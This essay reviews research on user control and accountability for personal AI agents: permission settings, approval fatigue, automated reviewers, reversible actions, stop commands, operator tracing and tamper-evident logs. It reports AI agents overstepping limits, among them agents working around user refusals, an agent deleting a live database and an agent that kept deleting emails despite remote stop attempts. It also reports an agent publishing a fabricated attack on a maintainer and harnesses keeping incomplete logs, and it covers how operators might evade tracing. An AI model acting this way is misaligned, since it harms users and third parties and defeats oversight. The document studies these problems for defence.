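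A refusal can also be too narrow. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give agents. One had refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, and users often want them to. But "you may not read my password file" differs from "do nothing that needs my password", and Salerno and colleagues want software to let users specify which they mean.

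The commercial agents mostly enforced limits by asking the user, and Michael and Roesner found that some settings did less than they appeared to:

- Claude offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking, and its log recorded that the action required no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft is harmless, but users could not switch the behaviour off without giving up the tool altogether.
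- ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings at all. It opened Gmail freely, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed approval for that.
- Codex had a visible switch for automated review, off by default. The switch covered every tool in the session, so a user could not trust the reviewer with the calendar and keep decisions about email.

Researchers have mostly pursued three aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that does not depend on AI. None of the 21 proposals achieves all three, though Michael and Roesner think this is technically feasible. The products largely make people choose between answering a great many requests and trusting an automated reviewer they can barely see or adjust.

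### Yan's experiment with people outside the software industry

Even when software enforces decisions well, somebody has to make them, and Yan compared three ways of doing so. The participants were the kind of people whom the makers of personal agents now hope to reach. On 4 and 5 August 2026, Yan recruited adults in the United States through an online testing service and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. After Yan excluded others for reasons fixed in advance, 113 people remained.

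Every participant supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, which included morning email, a trip to the airport and an evening wrap-up. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant tried to:

- call the airport to confirm the flight
- add travel insurance for $12
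- permanently delete an old work timesheet
- read recent bank transactions
- post publicly that the user was travelling
- buy a $25 airport lounge pass
- read private messages

One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, a language model that had judged each action before the study. It let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five of the required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. All three groups saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

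| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach requests that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds, including setting the rules |

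Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was less certain and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group, so the other two designs did not gain their advantage by blocking useful work.

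The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant each time. The 35 participants set 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114 of them, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. Of the 245 attempts at overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants received the other 199 as requests and approved 133 of them.

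It is less clear why they said yes so often. People who disliked a kind of action could have ruled it out with "never", leaving the more willing ones to face the requests. That could explain only part of the high approval rate, because counting all 31 blocked attempts as refused requests still gives a rate of 58 per cent, well above the 40 per cent in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps choosing "ask" makes people feel they have already been careful, but the experiment cannot test that idea because it compared whole designs and did not collect people's reasons.

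Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted, along with the lounge pass. But for private information, both attempts in the simulated day were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing the user wanted. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for it and 23 chose "ask", though they could not know in advance which cases would come up.

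Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes either. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but a person who sees a $12 insurance offer may decide they want it. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport. The figures therefore measure how often an agent gets to do more than the user asked, only some of which is harmful. Private messages are a harder case, because a user who lets the agent read them also decides for the people who wrote them.

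Participants reported high control in all three designs, and none of their ratings differed reliably between standing rules and the alternatives. A maker therefore cannot show that a permission system works by asking users whether they feel in control.

The session lasted about 11 minutes, and the day was scripted, with no real money or messages at stake. The four categories were coarse, and narrower rules might have led more people to commit themselves. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited extra people only for the group with standing rules, which weakens the comparison. Without the extra recruits, that group had only 16 people. The gap was still similar, at 25 points below approval of every action, so the weaker protection does not seem to come from the extra recruitment.

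### What happens when the requests keep coming

Approving every action worked best in Yan's experiment, but it may be impractical over a normal working day. Participants took 142 seconds to deal with 18 actions, or about 8 seconds each. At that rate, someone whose agent took 300 actions a day would spend about 40 minutes approving them. The figure of 300 is only an illustration, though Wang and colleagues note that a single programming task can trigger dozens of requests. Standing rules would not help much if people used them as Yan's participants did, because those participants still received requests for about 60 per cent of the actions. For 300 actions, that would mean about 180 requests a day.

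Few people would spend the 40 minutes. Most would start clicking without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people who have to approve too much stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

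A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax, relaying Anthropic's figures, reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked roughly 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer caught 89 per cent of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption, and the test used programming commands, not errands. But the human testers' decline over a session matches what users describe.

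Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee explained that reading everything defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, so actual attention may be lower.

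Fatigue also leads people to remove the protection. In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, users had let the agent act without asking, typically because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31 of the reports, the request gave too little information. For example, it might show a command such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

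Many of the practitioners surveyed also rule out some kinds of access altogether. 61.7 per cent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9 per cent to email or other personal information, and 56.1 per cent to full control of the machine. A programmer can follow that policy and still get code written, but the owner of a personal assistant can't, because reading their email is much of the assistant's job. Non-experts are therefore adopting agents for a use that most of these experienced users refuse.

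Researchers and companies disagree about whether a model should take over the decisions. Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved, because a request like "fix this bug" leaves out most of what the user would accept, and even a perfect model can't supply information it never received. They add that an attacker who can mislead the agent's model may also be able to mislead the reviewer. They also examined 21 agents in use in April 2026 and found that every one kept people involved through approvals, limits on scope or written rules. In August, however, Anthropic made automated review the default for several of its Claude Code plans.

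The evidence on each side concerns a different kind of decision. An automated reviewer can detect a command that wipes a disk, and fatigue doesn't affect it, but it has no way to determine whether a particular traveller wants a lounge pass. In Yan's experiment, the reviewer referred every case of overreach to the user, and overreach in that group went ahead only when the user approved it. It therefore makes sense for software to block plainly destructive actions, so that people can focus on the few choices that depend on what they want. No long trial has yet shown that non-experts do better under this arrangement.

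### Changing a rule, undoing an action and stopping the agent

People will often get their first rules wrong, so they need to be able to change them. Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users alter or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others describe systems that learn from users' decisions but give users no way to prevent or undo that learning. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. Yan suggests a safer version. If a user always approves messages to the same person, for example, the software proposes a rule for that person alone, which the user can accept or decline.

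Commercial agents are generally better at letting people change their settings, but Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder within the app once a user had granted it. A new session started without the access, but an old one still had it when the user reopened it. In *AC4A*, two permissions can overlap, so that removing one leaves the agent with the same access through the other. The user has to keep track of these overlaps.

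Permissions also tend to grow. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and nothing narrows it again. They blame overly broad settings for an accident in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit, which had permission to change live systems during development work, deleted a live database.

When a rule fails, the damage matters less if the user can reverse it. Of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage could be undone, 40 per cent described a loss that was at least partly permanent, and another 29 per cent described one that took substantial effort to repair. Their filesystem, YoloFS, therefore holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can restore them to an earlier state.

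Researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. None of the four agents reliably prevented the harm without YoloFS. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task, but the user could still decide whether to accept the changes. On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code asked for permission an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often.

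Making changes reversible thus seems to reduce both the harm and the number of questions. But the tests of hidden damage used tiny projects, and in the ordinary tasks a program replaced the user and approved every request. Nobody has yet shown that a tired person would read the final list of changes more carefully than separate requests.

Many of a personal agent's actions also affect more than its owner's files. An agent can move email to the trash instead of deleting it, but it can't unsend a message somebody has read or take back a password it has leaked. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. An agent could delay sending a message in the same way. Payments and disclosures of private information often can't be reversed, so asking the user for approval is most worth the interruption for these actions.

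The last resort is to stop the agent, which Yue could do only by running to her computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that she had repeatedly tried to stop it remotely. A stop command sent as a message has the same weakness as her original instruction, because it works only if the model follows it. It would be safer if the command ended the program directly, or if the owner could revoke the agent's logins from any device. The stop also has to cancel the agent's scheduled tasks, since an agent that runs on a timer could otherwise resume the job an hour later.

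### What steering by non-experts requires

A non-expert needs at least seven things to steer an agent, listed here roughly from the best supported to the least.

- Enforcement outside the model. The evidence that instructions alone fail is strong, with Yue's case and 56 of the reports on file damage. The tests of YoloFS also suggest that controlling effects works better than screening the wording of commands.
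- Few requests, kept for serious matters. Anthropic's test and the practitioners' own accounts both show attention declining as requests accumulate. Automated review is the remedy with the best results so far, but they come from a company that sells it. Users also need to be able to see when it is on and turn it off.
- Reversible actions. YoloFS worked well in software tests, but not yet with real users. Countdowns remain an untested proposal.
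- Consequences in plain words. A person can't judge a request that shows only an obscure command, and 31 of the file-damage reports involved uninformative requests. Plain words are not enough, since Yan's participants had them and still approved between 40 and 67 per cent of the overreach requests. None of these studies directly compared plain descriptions with technical ones.
- Safe defaults. Most of Yan's participants left their rules undecided, so whoever writes the starting rules will decide a great deal, whether that is the harness's maintainers or an association that the operator trusts. Under users' own rules, 36 of 70 attempts to read private information went ahead, and a default of "never" would have stopped them all if users had kept it. No experiment has tested whether they would.
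- Permissions that the user can see and withdraw. Michael and Roesner documented how often this is missing, and more than half of the surveyed practitioners wanted lasting records and finer controls. Nobody has measured whether these would lead non-experts to correct their rules.
- A stop that works from anywhere and does not depend on the model. The case for it rests on Yue's experience and on plain reasoning. None of these studies tested whether an ordinary user can stop an agent in time.

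## Tracing an agent to a person who answers for it

An operator may have every control over an agent and still leave it running unattended. Anyone it harms then first has to find out whose agent it is. Scott Shambaugh faced this problem in February 2026. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project had been receiving a surge of poor contributions written with AI, and had adopted a rule that new code must involve a human who can show that they understand the changes.

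An agent using the account crabby-rathbun and the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task that, as Willison notes, was labelled "Good first issue". The maintainers reserve such tasks for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing this one up than the change itself would have taken him. He closed the agent's proposal because he hoped to teach somebody who might stay with the project.

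The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, then published an 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh. It had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The agent later posted an apology and continued submitting code to other projects.

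Shambaugh could not find out who owned the agent. Anyone can run OpenClaw at home without registering, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an unverified account on X. He asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished. In a later post, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he set a test for anyone who claimed to run the agent. They had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Passing the test would prove that they controlled the agent without revealing their name.

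The Decoder reports that somebody came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source projects without human help. The operator apologised, and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before it appeared. The AI Incident Database lists the person who deployed the agent as unknown.

### Whether anyone told the agent to attack

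Shambaugh thought it "more than likely" that no human had told the agent to write the post. His best evidence is a record of its GitHub activity. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. That strongly suggests the software was running by itself, but the record cannot rule out that an operator ordered the post with one short message. Shambaugh said the question remained open.

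The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, could explain why it wrote the indignant post without being told to. OpenClaw's default version contains instructions to "have opinions" and to "be resourceful before asking", along with an invitation to update the file over time. Shambaugh suggests that the owner added a description of a scientific coding specialist. The model might then have treated the rejection as an attack on that role, and the post as a resourceful way to respond.

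The operator later pointed to two lines in the file, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and could not say which version of the model had added or changed them. This fits Shambaugh's explanation, but an operator who wanted to avoid blame could say the same. Shambaugh had asked for a dated history of the file, which would help settle the matter.

He thinks it matters less than many people believe whether somebody ordered the attack. If somebody did, harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. If nobody did, people are running software that may attack whoever gets in its way. The answer still affects how much blame the operator deserves, and only someone who can question the operator is likely to find it.

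Shambaugh called it impossible to find out whose computer such an agent runs on, and for a private person it nearly is. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that investigators with legal powers can usually trace a single incident by combining platform records, server logs and payments. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

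### The chain from an action to a name

Routine tracing needs four things.

1. An identifier for the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines an identifier as an attribute that every agent in a given domain has and no two of them share. The account name crabby-rathbun qualifies within GitHub. "Runs on OpenClaw" does not, because many agents share it. The paper prefers decentralised identifiers, which software generates cryptographically and which are unique worldwide without a central office. An agent can hold a secret key that belongs to its identifier and use it to sign what it does. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
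2. A link to a person. Somebody verifies who the operator is and records that the identifier belongs to them.
3. A record of what the operator delegated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that state what an agent may do, expire after a time and cannot pass from one agent to another.
4. A procedure for disclosure. Someone with a complaint applies to a body that can decide whether to reveal the name.

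Of these, MJ Rathbun had only an account name. A record of delegation would have shown whether the operator had allowed the agent to publish posts, but not whether they had asked for this one.

Other safeguards do not replace the chain from an agent to a person who answers for it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring agents, rating their reputations and blocking harmful actions are all useful, but that none gives an injured person somebody to sue. That seems right for legal remedies, but many complaints can be resolved without a lawsuit. Shambaugh wanted the file and an explanation, and an operator can supply both under a pseudonym.

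### Four designs for registering agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an early proposal by Alan Chan and co-authors, would give an ID to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. People who deal with that instance could use the ID to look up information such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. The deployer, meaning whoever puts the system into service, could issue the ID. This suits a company that serves many customers, but a person who runs OpenClaw at home is their own deployer and would be vouching for themselves.

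ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, uses a public program as the issuer. Anyone can register an agent and receive a digital token that links to the agent's description. Companion registries hold feedback from clients and the results of outside checks. The token belongs to a blockchain address, and the standard does not require the holder to prove who they are. An agent can therefore build up a public reputation while its operator stays as anonymous as MJ Rathbun's.

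The other two designs start from a legally verified owner. He et al. describe a national system that Chinese state bodies have built. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that humans own and AI agents run.

| Design | Who issues the identity | Who checks it | Who can name the operator | What happens to an agent that never registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
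| IDs for AI systems | The deployer | People and services that deal with the agent | The deployer, if it knows who the user is | Others may decline to deal with it |
| ERC-8004 | A program on a blockchain, for anyone who asks | Anyone | Nobody, through the registry alone | It lacks a public track record |
| China's national system | A state information body, after another body has verified the person | Services that choose to demand a credential | A legal authority that compels both bodies | It remains lawful, but some services may reject it |
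| A-corps | A public registry of companies | Businesses and platforms, under a legal duty | Investigators, through the registry | The law would bar it from significant dealings and penalise evasion |

### Splitting the knowledge between two agencies

The Chinese design tries to make an agent traceable without revealing its operator to the services it uses. The operator first proves their identity, partly through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The Ministry sends the State Information Center a reference number and confirmation that the person is real, but no name. The operator then installs the Center's connector alongside their agent and registers the agent's public key, and the Center issues a credential stating that a verified person operates the agent.

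When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it presents a new proof based on that credential, and the service keeps the proof. To learn the person's name, a legal authority must first compel the Center to hand over the agent's reference number, and then compel the Ministry to match that number to a person. The Ministry can identify only the people and the Center only the agents, so a thief or a curious employee at either one would get only half of the link.

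If GitHub had required such a credential, it could have confirmed that MJ Rathbun had a verified owner. Shambaugh still could not have looked up the owner's name, and would have had to persuade an authority to act on an insulting blog post. He et al. acknowledge this drawback for victims, but argue that a private right to unmask operators would also help prying online services, and apps that pool their records, to find out who is behind an agent.

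The separation depends on both agencies following procedure. They belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops an improper request. The system does not notify a person when an authority obtains their name. Each agency can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check a complete trace. The Ministry also runs China's police, so an investigator may already work for one of the two agencies meant to limit investigators.

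He and colleagues concede most of this. They accept that a cryptographic design in which several key holders must cooperate to recover a name would resist abuse better, but add that the state would probably appoint those key holders too. They think such a system is defensible only where courts credibly restrain the tracing authority, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition. Their candour is welcome, since they include the system's architect and staff of the bodies that operate it, but the case for the design depends on the question they leave open.

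Besides allowing disclosure, the system lets the Center block a person's agents from services that check credentials, without learning who the person is, if an authorised agency formally requests it. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may request a block or how an operator could appeal.

### A company for the agent to act through

An A-corp could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Its human owner would give a master key to a managing agent, which could issue limited tokens to other agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine one agent that may inspect a home's network settings but not change them, and another that may spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check the token against a public registry, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. After an incident, investigators could follow the token back to the master key, the A-corp and its owner.

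The proposal is less clear about who could look up that owner. Arbel and colleagues write that A-corps "publicly tie AI actions to known humans". But they also compare the credential to a credit card, where the merchant sees that the card is valid and the bank keeps the customer's name confidential unless legal process requires disclosure. A law would have to choose between a public list of owners and a confidential one, which would affect privacy very differently.

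Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it and had no chance to check its credentials. Some agents will present false credentials. Some counterparties, such as money launderers, prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and others will skip the check because it costs money and loses customers. They argue that the law should therefore require agents to present credentials in significant dealings and businesses to verify them. Penalties could include making a business that failed to check jointly liable for the harm.

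This argument applies to the Chinese system too, since its operators also register by choice. But founding a company seems excessive for someone who wants help with their email. Arbel and colleagues allow for a lighter version that covers only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

### Counting agents that copy themselves

Registration assumes that people can tell where one agent ends and another begins. In a story that Arbel and colleagues set in 2030, a householder lets an agent based on Anthropic's Claude improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-weight agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the agent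 that approved the connection.

It is unclear whether this story involves one agent, eighteen or more. Copies may share a goal or pursue different ones, and agents built on different models may work together as closely as copies do. Some agents last only a few minutes, and longer-lived ones can change piece by piece. An OpenClaw operator can replace an agent's model and rewrite its SOUL.md file on the same day, and no obvious rule determines whether the result is still the agent that somebody registered.

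Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an action to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out the particular AI agent, with its own stable goals, that took the action. Thin identity doesn't require counting agents, as long as all the copies act under credentials from the same owner. In the Chinese system, agents that a parent agent creates can share its key and credential. A trace then leads to the right owner but can't show which copy acted, which makes the fault harder to find and repair. Separate tokens for each copy, as in an A-corp, would show which one acted.

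The case for thick identity is more speculative. Owners cannot foresee everything their agents will do, so Arbel and colleagues want the law to influence the agents directly. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. If an A-corp holds those resources, a fine makes the goal harder to reach, so the managing agents have a reason to avoid harm and to delegate only to agents whose goals match their own. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and those that behave like a single coherent actor would remain.

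This is a prediction about a market that does not exist yet. It also fits home agents poorly. The owner usually pays for the electricity and the model subscription, so a fine would affect the owner much more than the agent. Finding someone to answer for a home agent requires only the thin kind.

### Tracing an agent that never registered

All these schemes work best on operators who are willing to register. For the others, Chocron and colleagues propose using the records that a model company already keeps about its customers. An authorised investigator places a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The canary might be an odd reference code, such as "RMA-7T4Q19", in a support message. The harness passes the text to the model, so the code ends up in the company's logs. The investigator then gives the company the code and a narrow time window, and the company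 searches for the account that received the code.

An operator who expects this can have a program rewrite incoming text before it reaches the model. The investigator then uses features that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call or the subject and layout of a web page. Removing them would hide the agent but also stop it from doing its job. Chocron and colleagues report almost perfect detection with simple codes when operators did not try to evade them, and robust results with these task features when operators did.

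The method might have worked on MJ Rathbun, which was still replying in the discussion of its code after the attack. But outsiders didn't know which model it used, so an investigator might have had to ask several companies. The method also needs an agent that is still active, a company that keeps logs and an account in the operator's real name. It doesn't work on a model that runs on the operator's own machine. So the least traceable home agent is one with an open-weight model and no registration, and investigators would have to find its owner through its email, web hosting or internet connection.

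Canaries also give model companies some control over who gets identified. Chocron and colleagues would have companies accept requests from the police, a platform's abuse team or another accountable organisation. They want the company to authenticate every request, limit the number of requests and keep records for audit. The company would still need proper legal process to disclose the operator's details, but it could warn the operator or suspend the account before a court had considered the matter.

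### Surveillance, missing papers and rented names

Operators can have good reasons to stay anonymous. A person who uses an agent to ask about an illness or criticise an employer may not want every website to know their name. The Chinese system hides the name from services but still creates a great deal of information about its users. The Center can group all of one person's agents into a single profile, and one further disclosure would link that profile to a name. Services can compare their records of the same agent because its public identifier is the same everywhere. An agent that books one household's appointments may reveal its owner's identity through those bookings.

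A different reference number for each agent would stop the Center from building that profile, but it would also make it harder to block all of one person's agents at once. He and colleagues suggest letting the state hold the link if operators have more reason to fear private companies. If they have more reason to fear the state, people should hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal, as they do with the European Union's digital identity wallet. But an operator can then choose to reveal nothing, even after their agent has harmed someone.

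Identity checks also exclude people who cannot obtain a credential, who may include refugees without a recognised document and foreigners outside the national system. Registration may be voluntary in law, but He and colleagues accept that the pressure to register grows as more services demand it. A possible remedy is to let an organisation answer for the agent. The Chinese system already accepts registered organisations as owners, so a charity or a users' association could in principle take this role for members it knows. Those members would avoid the official check, but the organisation would gain power over them and be exposed to the consequences of their mistakes.

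Stolen and rented identities cause the opposite problem by letting people pass the check who should fail it. Every system that requires real names has produced a black market in verified accounts, according to He and colleagues, who expect the same here. The Chinese system verifies a person once and then lets them add any number of agents, so a criminal needs to pay or deceive only one person to obtain many credentials. Tracing would then correctly identify the registered owner, who might know nothing useful about the agent. A registered name is therefore better treated as the start of an investigation than as proof of who is to blame. A fresh check for each agent would make it harder to obtain many credentials this way, but it would also inconvenience honest operators.

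### Requiring identity only for some actions

The most promising reply to these objections is to ask for identity only where an action can seriously affect someone else. An agent that sorts its owner's photographs would then need no identity. Chan and co-authors thought IDs were most justified where a system could have a large impact, such as by making payments or contacting real people. The Chinese system lets each service choose whether to demand proof for every call or for none.

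The matplotlib case shows how difficult it is to decide which agent activities should be traceable. A rule for finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure would not have covered it, since the agent only proposed code and published a blog post. A rule for contacting people would have covered the code proposal but perhaps not the post. Extending the rule to everything an agent publishes would restrict anonymous speech for people who use agents but not for anyone else. Chocron and colleagues note that human attackers are also hard to trace.

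Shambaugh called for policy on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, with platforms required to enforce it. A credential that confirms an agent has a verified owner, without naming them, would meet much of this demand. GitHub could require one from automated accounts, and an independent body could disclose the owner's name after a serious complaint. This would work only if platforms turned away agents without a credential and operators could not pass their agents off as human. The independent body would need public rules, an appeals process and regular reports on how often it names people, which He and colleagues also recommend for their own system.

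### Standards at the end of 2026

China has gone furthest towards a government system for ordinary operators. According to He and colleagues, their system is built, under internal testing and due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. Their account predates the opening and contains no figures on use. They have promised to publish how often authorities trace an operator, where government data rules allow it, and to treat a low number with caution, since it could reflect deterrence or just that few people had joined.

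Identity companies such as Okta and Ping Identity register each agent and tie it to a human or organisational sponsor. They mainly serve organisations that need to track their own agents, so their products do little to help a stranger who receives a message from an agent on somebody's home computer. ERC-8004 is open to anyone but does not verify the agent's owner. A-corps remain a proposal, although Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software, and Arbel and colleagues regard A-corps as a short step from these.

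The Singapore Consensus suggests that model developers supply verifiable information about the model and signal major changes to it, that agent developers build the system that issues credentials, and that deployers manage those credentials and renew them when the agent or model changes. For a home agent, the deployer is the operator. An operator who also fine-tunes an open-weight model would take on part of the model developer's job. Few non-experts could do all this by hand, so the harness would have to automate most of it.

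None of these arrangements yet works across borders. He and colleagues write that countries have no agreement to recognise each other's agent identities. They predict that states with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from states without them. Whether a victim abroad ever learns an operator's name could then depend on the operator's country.

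## Seeing what many private agents do without watching every user

Once investigators have traced an agent to its operator, a forum still has to find out what the agent did. A court needs the facts of one case, while a parliament considering a new rule needs to know how common such cases are, including among agents nobody has complained about. An authority could learn both by collecting records of everything every agent does, but it would then hold the private correspondence of every operator and everyone who writes to them.

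### Four kinds of opacity

Nobody can yet work out from a model's billions of parameters why it chose a particular action. Even with a full copy of the model behind MJ Rathbun, Shambaugh could not have established why it answered a rejection with an attack. This matters most to bodies that judge whether a model is safe to release, because they have to predict its behaviour. A court can often rule without knowing why a model acted as it did, much as it can hold a dog's owner liable without knowing why the dog bit.

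An agent may also be opaque because it runs on a private machine. In the iPad example, the user's laptop holds a record of how the receipt reached the group chat, but the father cannot open it. This is the main obstacle for affected people and for the courts and data protection authorities they turn to. It is more legal than technical, since a judge can order the user to hand over the file.

A court order reveals less when an agent runs on sealed hardware. If police seized a machine running one of the self-funding agents on Spore.fun, they could not read the agent's memory, even with help from the machine's owner. Investigators would have to rely on what leaves the machine, mainly messages and payments.

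Finally, nobody sees the population of agents as a whole. The maintainers of an open-source project can count the automated proposals in their own queue, but not how many agents are sending them to other projects. Legislatures, regulators and harness maintainers need to see the whole population because they make rules for many agents at once. Even companies lack a full view of their own agents. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists, almost all of whom wanted to start with a list of which agents existed and who owned them. Elsayed and Jones work for a company that sells governance software, but the complaint is believable. A company may at least inspect its own computers, but a government has no general right to inspect the ones in people's homes.

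### Logs that stay with the operator until something goes wrong

The simplest way to protect privacy is to leave each agent's log on its operator's machine and open it only after an incident. OpenClaw already saves such a log. In a dispute, a forum could demand only the log from the relevant hour, although even that may include messages from people who have nothing to do with the case.

The log also has to be accurate, and usually the harness alone writes it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Records already have gaps even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool instruction at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected them and saved neither the model's reply nor the rejection. In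 one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool instructions for this or a similar reason, and none showed that anything was missing.

Careful reading is a poor way to find such faults. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, then asked AI models and people to tell the altered records from the originals. People voting in groups of three flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals. One model flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but also 42 per cent of the originals. The researchers made the alterations hard to spot, so cruder ones would probably be easier to detect.

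An operator who fears blame might also edit the log afterwards. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code computed from the one before, so a later change breaks the sequence. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested this on a log of 10,000 entries, and the chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It could not expose an operator who kept two complete versions and showed whichever was more convenient. To prevent that, the operator has to give an outsider a code for the log while the agent is still working.

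A hash chain also doesn't guarantee that an entry is true. When Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent entries as it ran, all 28 false records passed the chain's verification.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, from December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute, and an assistant that sorts its owner's email is unlikely to count as high-risk.

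### Records that somebody else writes

A record is much easier to check when it can be compared with one that the operator does not control. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent sends documents by email. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent's log is signed and intact, and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which the agent does not control, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account.

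Zhao points out that a claim that every email was approved is easier to refute than to confirm. One email shown to lack approval refutes it, but approved emails can confirm it only if an independent record would have shown any unapproved ones.

People or companies other than the operator may also hold records of what a home agent does. An email provider keeps its own copy of sent mail, and the forty people in the group chat received the receipt. If the agent uses a company's model, the company may also store what passes between the harness and the model. Dai and colleagues kept a separate record of this traffic. By comparing it with the harness's log, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records. The drawback is that a company stores the operator's correspondence. This check doesn't work for a fully local agent, because an operator willing to fake one record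 could fake a second on the same computer.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes receipts that would avoid a central store of readable messages. When a service receives a request from an agent, it signs a short receipt with the time, the type of action, whether the action succeeded, and codes that match the exact input and output. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, which is included in the agent's access token, so that only the owner can read it. It then adds the encrypted receipt to a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed.

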